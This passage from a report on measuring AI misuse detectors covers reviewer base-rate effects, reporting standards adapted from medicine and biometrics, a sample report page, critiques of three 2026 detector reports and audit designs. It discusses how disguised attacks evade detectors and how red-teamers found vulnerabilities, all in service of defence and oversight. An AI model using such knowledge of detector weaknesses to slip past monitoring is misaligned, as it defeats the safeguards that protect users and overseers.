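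For a reviewer, the relevant prevalence is the share of flags that are real. In the running example it is 1.6%, close to the prevalence at which the radiologists missed 30% of cancers. If reviewers dismissed 30% of the 80 real flags, the system would catch 56 of the day's 100 attempts. With the 12% miss rate from the session, it would catch 70. Lowering the false-positive rate could therefore increase the number of attempts caught, because real cases would make up a larger share of the flags that reviewers see.

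All of this evidence comes from people looking at images, and reading a flagged conversation may be different. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every case whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people classified single items without feedback and often broadened a category as its members became rarer. Reviewing a flag resembles classification at least as much as search, and reviewers probably seldom learn whether they were right, so they might start to count borderline chemistry questions as misuse. Either shift would distort the predictive value that a company calculates from its reviewers' decisions.

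Several remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Kunar and colleagues told untrained volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, compared with 20% for most people. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, but signing a pledge to do one's best did not help with mammograms.

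Planting known cases is more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a known T to every 250 real ones, and revealing the answer each time, helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Airports already project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each image.

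To raise the share of real cases from 1.6% to 10%, the example company would have to add about 476 known cases of misuse to the 5,080 flags each day, which would take reviewers another 40 hours a day. The added cases would have to cover many kinds of misuse, or reviewers might get better only at spotting the familiar ones. Planting a few cases a week would take almost no extra time and would hardly change what reviewers expect, but over a year the company could use them to measure how many real cases reviewers dismiss under normal conditions.

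## What a report of detector performance should contain

Readers can do the calculations in the earlier sections only if developers publish the inputs. Written rules in medicine and biometrics specify which numbers a test report should contain, and most of these rules suit misuse detectors with little change.

### Rules from medicine and biometrics

The best-known reporting checklist in medicine is STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. Its current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. The Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives similar advice to manufacturers who want to sell a test in the United States. In biometrics, the ISO/IEC testing standard has a chapter on reporting. The FIDO Alliance,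 an industry body that promotes passwordless login, certifies fingerprint and face recognition products under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

STARD calls for "estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision". FDA guidance is more specific, recommending two-sided 95% confidence intervals and reporting each rate as both a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%. In its example, a test correctly gives a negative result to 168 of 169 people without the condition. The specificity is 99.4%, but the interval runs from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.3%.

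The FIDO Alliance certifies a product only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for each error rate is within the limit. A 2017 revision set that confidence level and a minimum of 245 test subjects. That many people form 29,890 pairs, close to the 30,000 that the rule of 3 requires for a false match rate of one in 10,000. But the pairs share people, so they amount to fewer independent tests. An 80% interval is also less strict than a 95% bound. If n independent tests produce no errors, the upper end of a two-sided 80% interval is 2.3/n instead of 3/n.

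Published results can omit the number of attempts behind an error rate. According to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*, a fingerprint system passed with a false accept rate of 0% against a limit of 1%. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't interpret the 0%.

Under STARD, a report should state where and when researchers found the participants, whether they formed "a consecutive, random, or convenience series", and which other conditions the people without the disease had. For a misuse detector, the equivalent of that last item is the share of hard negatives. FDA also restricts use of the term "specificity": "Results from patients outside the intended use population should not be labeled as 'specificity.'" By that rule, testing the second stage of a two-stage detector on ordinary text, rather than on the text the first stage passes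 to it, does not measure that stage's false-positive rate.

Under STARD, authors should define each threshold, explain why they chose it, and state whether it was pre-specified or exploratory. The FDA recommends testing the final version of the product.

Both documents also cover the cases that drop out of a study. FDA asks researchers to report how many subjects they planned to test, tested, analysed and omitted. It considers discarding unclear results inappropriate, and suggests calculating the error rates twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. STARD calls for a diagram showing how participants moved through the study.

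The FDA also recommends that a study report *agreement* instead of sensitivity and specificity when its reference method is unreliable, as most AI judges are, because the study then measures only agreement with that method. It warns against correcting labels only where the test and the reference disagree, and knows of no valid way to estimate both error rates from such corrections. A developer who rechecks only the negatives that the detector flagged should therefore also report the original counts and recheck a random sample of unflagged cases.

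Few of these rules are binding. STARD is voluntary, FDA describes its guidance as non-binding, and ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a contract or certification scheme adopts them. FIDO has adopted this one, so companies must follow it to get FIDO's certificate. Login devices with biometrics need a certified component only at FIDO's security level 3 and above, according to Biometric Update.

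Voluntary reporting checklists seem to change little. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, first appeared in 2003. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies afterwards included only 1.4 more of its items on average (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2).

### A one-page report

The table is a one-page report format for misuse detectors, based on these rules. The entries are for an invented detector that raised six false alarms on 20,000 harmless exchanges.

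| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector and use | Version 4, guarding one named model; a flag leads to a refusal |
| Unit of alarm | One exchange (a prompt and its answer) |
| Source of negatives | Random live traffic from 1 to 14 September 2026, at most one exchange per user |
| Cases left out | 20,500 drawn; 400 dropped as repeats from the same user and 100 because users had deleted them; 20,000 tested |
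| Labels | Reviewers who could not see the detector's decisions read all 6 flagged exchanges and 500 random others, and found no misuse; the rest presumed harmless |
| Threshold | Locked on 20 August, using 30,000 other harmless exchanges, 8 of which scored above it; this was the only test |
| False alarms | 6/20,000 = 0.030%; 95% upper bound 0.059% |
| Sensitivity at this threshold | Plainly worded attacks: 90/100 (95% interval 82% to 95%); attacks disguised by a language model: 70/100 (60% to 79%) |
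| False alarms by topic | Computer security: 3/300 = 1.0% (upper bound 2.6%); chemistry and biology: 2/400 = 0.5% (1.6%); everything else: 1/19,300 = 0.005% (0.025%) |
| Predictive value | 0.3% if 1 in a million exchanges is misuse; 2.6% if 1 in 100,000; 21% if 1 in 10,000 |

The observed false-positive rate is 0.03%, but the data on the page only support a claim that the true rate is below 0.06%, not that it is below 0.05%. In the running example of 10 million exchanges a day, the company should expect about 3,000 false alarms daily and prepare for up to 5,900.

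The developer could have claimed a false-positive rate below 0.05% only with four or fewer false alarms in 20,000 negatives. A detector with a true rate of 0.03% would meet that limit only 29% of the time, so the test was too small to support the claim reliably. A test of about 90,000 negatives would have given such a detector a 90% chance of supporting it. The STARD checklist includes the intended sample size and the reasoning behind it, and working these out would have exposed the problem before anyone collected data.

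The breakdown by topic matters more to some users than the overall false-positive rate does. Computer security makes up 1.5% of the test exchanges but half of the false alarms. Its false-positive rate is 1%, although that estimate is based on only three false alarms.

The predictive values are based on the assumption that half of all attacks are disguised, which makes the overall sensitivity 80%. If the false-positive rate is at its upper bound, the predictive values fall to 0.1%, 1.3% and 12%. A company that knows more about the mix of attacks should use its own weights and state them.

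People need to label only 506 exchanges, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. The 500 unflagged exchanges among them are too small a sample to rule out some hidden misuse. By the rule of 3, up to 0.6% of all unflagged exchanges could be misuse, but removing that many would change the measured false-positive rate only from 0.0300% to 0.0302%.

### Three reports from 2026

The next table compares three detector reports with the page. It covers the final system and its trial on live traffic from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the probes for Gemini from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and Ant Group's report on SingProbe, an openly available set of probes for 29 language models.

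| Item | Cunningham and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Ant Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of negatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of negatives | No | Partly | No |
| How they were labelled | No | Partly | Partly |
| How the threshold was set | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| False alarms as a count, with a bound | No | Partly | No |
| Sensitivity at that threshold, with an interval | Partly | Partly | No |
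| Rates by group | No | Yes | Partly |
| Predictive value | No | No | No |

Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic, which is better evidence about ordinary use than any public dataset. The paper doesn't report the total traffic, but this is fairly minor because a month of it is presumably a very large sample. The lack of labels matters more, since it leaves the false-positive rate and the predictive value unknown. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but they omit the number, which a chemist deciding whether to use the service would want most.

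The paper does give useful counts for attacks. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, or 0.005 per thousand, which the paper presents as the lowest rate of the four systems tested. Even if the attempts were independent, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the observed rates for the other three systems (0.009, 0.009 and 0.019). These counts alone therefore can't establish that the final system is the most robust, although it may well be.

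Cunningham and colleagues also broke the rule about locked settings in one comparison. When they combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. This probably had little effect on the result for their best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well.

Kramár and colleagues come closest to providing the report this section describes. They set thresholds on separate validation data, list the sizes of their main test sets, and report error rates for each kind of prompt. Their main table has no confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them for the ordinary prompts.

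Doing the same for the attacks is harder, because the published numbers don't agree. An appendix lists 918 short attacks in the test set, but no whole number of misses out of 918 gives the selected probe's miss rate of 8.58%. 37 misses out of 431 do, and the short-attack miss rates of 15 of the 16 detectors fit a total of 431. For long attacks, the appendix lists 1,718 test cases but also describes dropping 1,711 of the 2,147 in the whole collection because they overlapped with the training data, which would leave only 436. The researchers probably filtered the test sets after compiling the list. The effect on the short attacks is modest, since 37 misses in 431 give an interval of about 6% to 12%, but printing "37/431" in the table would have removed the doubt.

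Ant Group reports the lowest false-positive rate of the three, 0.01% for the larger of its two main models. This is the equally weighted average over five public collections: two of mathematics problems, one of programming tasks, one of science questions and one of general instructions. The rate was 0.07% on the general instructions and 0.00% on the other four. If the test used the whole collection of about 15,000 instructions, 0.07% is roughly ten false alarms. A service whose users mostly ask general questions can expect a rate nearer 0.07% than 0.01%, before counting any hard negatives.

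The 0.01% rate also applies only to the part of SingProbe that judges answers. The part that judges users' requests flagged 0.08% of them on average, and 0.25% of the general instructions. Ant Group warns that nobody had fully checked the five collections for unsafe content, and calls its results "apparent" false-positive rates.

Two of Ant Group's other tests conflict with the FDA recommendations on labels. In a test on freshly generated answers, Ant Group treated the majority vote of three other detectors as the correct label. FDA would call the result agreement, because a detector that was right when the majority was wrong would be scored as wrong. For a new benchmark of partly unsafe answers, Ant Group kept only examples whose original labels three AI judges unanimously accepted, which removes unclear examples along with mislabelled ones.

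None of the three reports gives a predictive value, perhaps because the companies don't know how common misuse is. They could still report predictive values for a range of assumed rates of misuse, as the invented page does.

### Objections to disclosure

Most of the page wouldn't help attackers, though companies could object that it would. Someone trying to evade a detector learns almost nothing from the number of harmless exchanges in a test or the number of false alarms. The page also omits the threshold and the text of any example.

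The objection is stronger for sensitivity. An attacker who reads that a detector catches 90% of plainly worded attacks and 70% of disguised ones learns to use a disguise. Kramár and colleagues published a larger gap, but their disguises were of a kind that attackers would try anyway. For methods that aren't yet public, a company could withhold the breakdown, show it to an auditor, and publish it once it has fixed the weakness. Anthropic did something similar when the paper introducing its new design described two kinds of attack that had worked against the old one. A company could also publish everything about false alarms and restrict the report on attacks. This separation has a precedent in the ISO/IEC standard, which covers chance errors and excludes deliberate attempts to defeat the system.

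Privacy constrains the test, because reviewers have to read some users' conversations, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the results, which contain only counts. Kramár and colleagues tested on user traffic after removing personal information, and published the totals. A company that keeps its total traffic secret can still publish the sample size, which doesn't reveal the total. FIDO faced a similar problem with fingerprints and faces, and a 2017 revision of its rules specified information that laboratories should leave out of their reports.

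The third objection is that models change faster than studies finish. Cancer researchers wait a year to learn who was healthy, and a company may replace its model several times in a year. A false-alarm test is much faster, because the service in the running example handles 20,000 exchanges in about three minutes and two reviewers could finish the 506 readings in under a week. A company could repeat the test for every release, and would have to, because a new model needs a new probe and a new threshold.

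Measuring sensitivity takes longer than measuring the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system alone. A company may therefore have to release a new version with attack results from the old one. In that case, the page should give the date and version for each row, so that readers can rely on the new false-alarm figures while treating the sensitivity as provisional.

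### What an auditor could check in private

A company that won't publish the page could let an outsider verify it and publish only the conclusion, such as "at most 0.06% of harmless exchanges flagged, with 95% confidence". FIDO certification already works much like this. A laboratory accredited by the FIDO Alliance tests the product and reports to the alliance, which decides whether to certify it. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports that testing for the alliance's face verification programme involves at least 10,000 verifications and checks accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders.

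Before the test, the company would give an auditor a cryptographic hash of the misuse detector and its threshold, a short code that changes if anyone alters either of them. The auditor would then choose the random numbers that select the sample, so the company couldn't pick easy exchanges. The auditor could work on the company's own computers, so no text would need to leave them. The auditor could confirm that no user appears twice in the sample, count the flags, and read the flagged exchanges along with a random sample of the others. The auditor should also inspect the log of earlier tests to make sure the company has counted every attempt.

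Afterwards, the auditor could check that the company uses the detector it submitted. For example, the auditor could send a few hundred exchanges with known results through ordinary accounts and see whether the service refuses the same ones that the submitted detector flagged. This works only if flags have a visible effect. If the detector silently refers accounts to reviewers, the auditor would need access to the live system's records.

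Companies already give outsiders some access of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. Those tests looked for attacks that the system missed, but companies could also trust such organizations to count false alarms.

An auditor could also bring harmless examples. If the detector flags none of 6,000 independent ones, the result supports an upper limit of 0.05% on the false-positive rate without relying on the company's sampling, but only for text like the auditor's. Misuse that the detector misses in live traffic would be as hard for the auditor to find as it is for the company.
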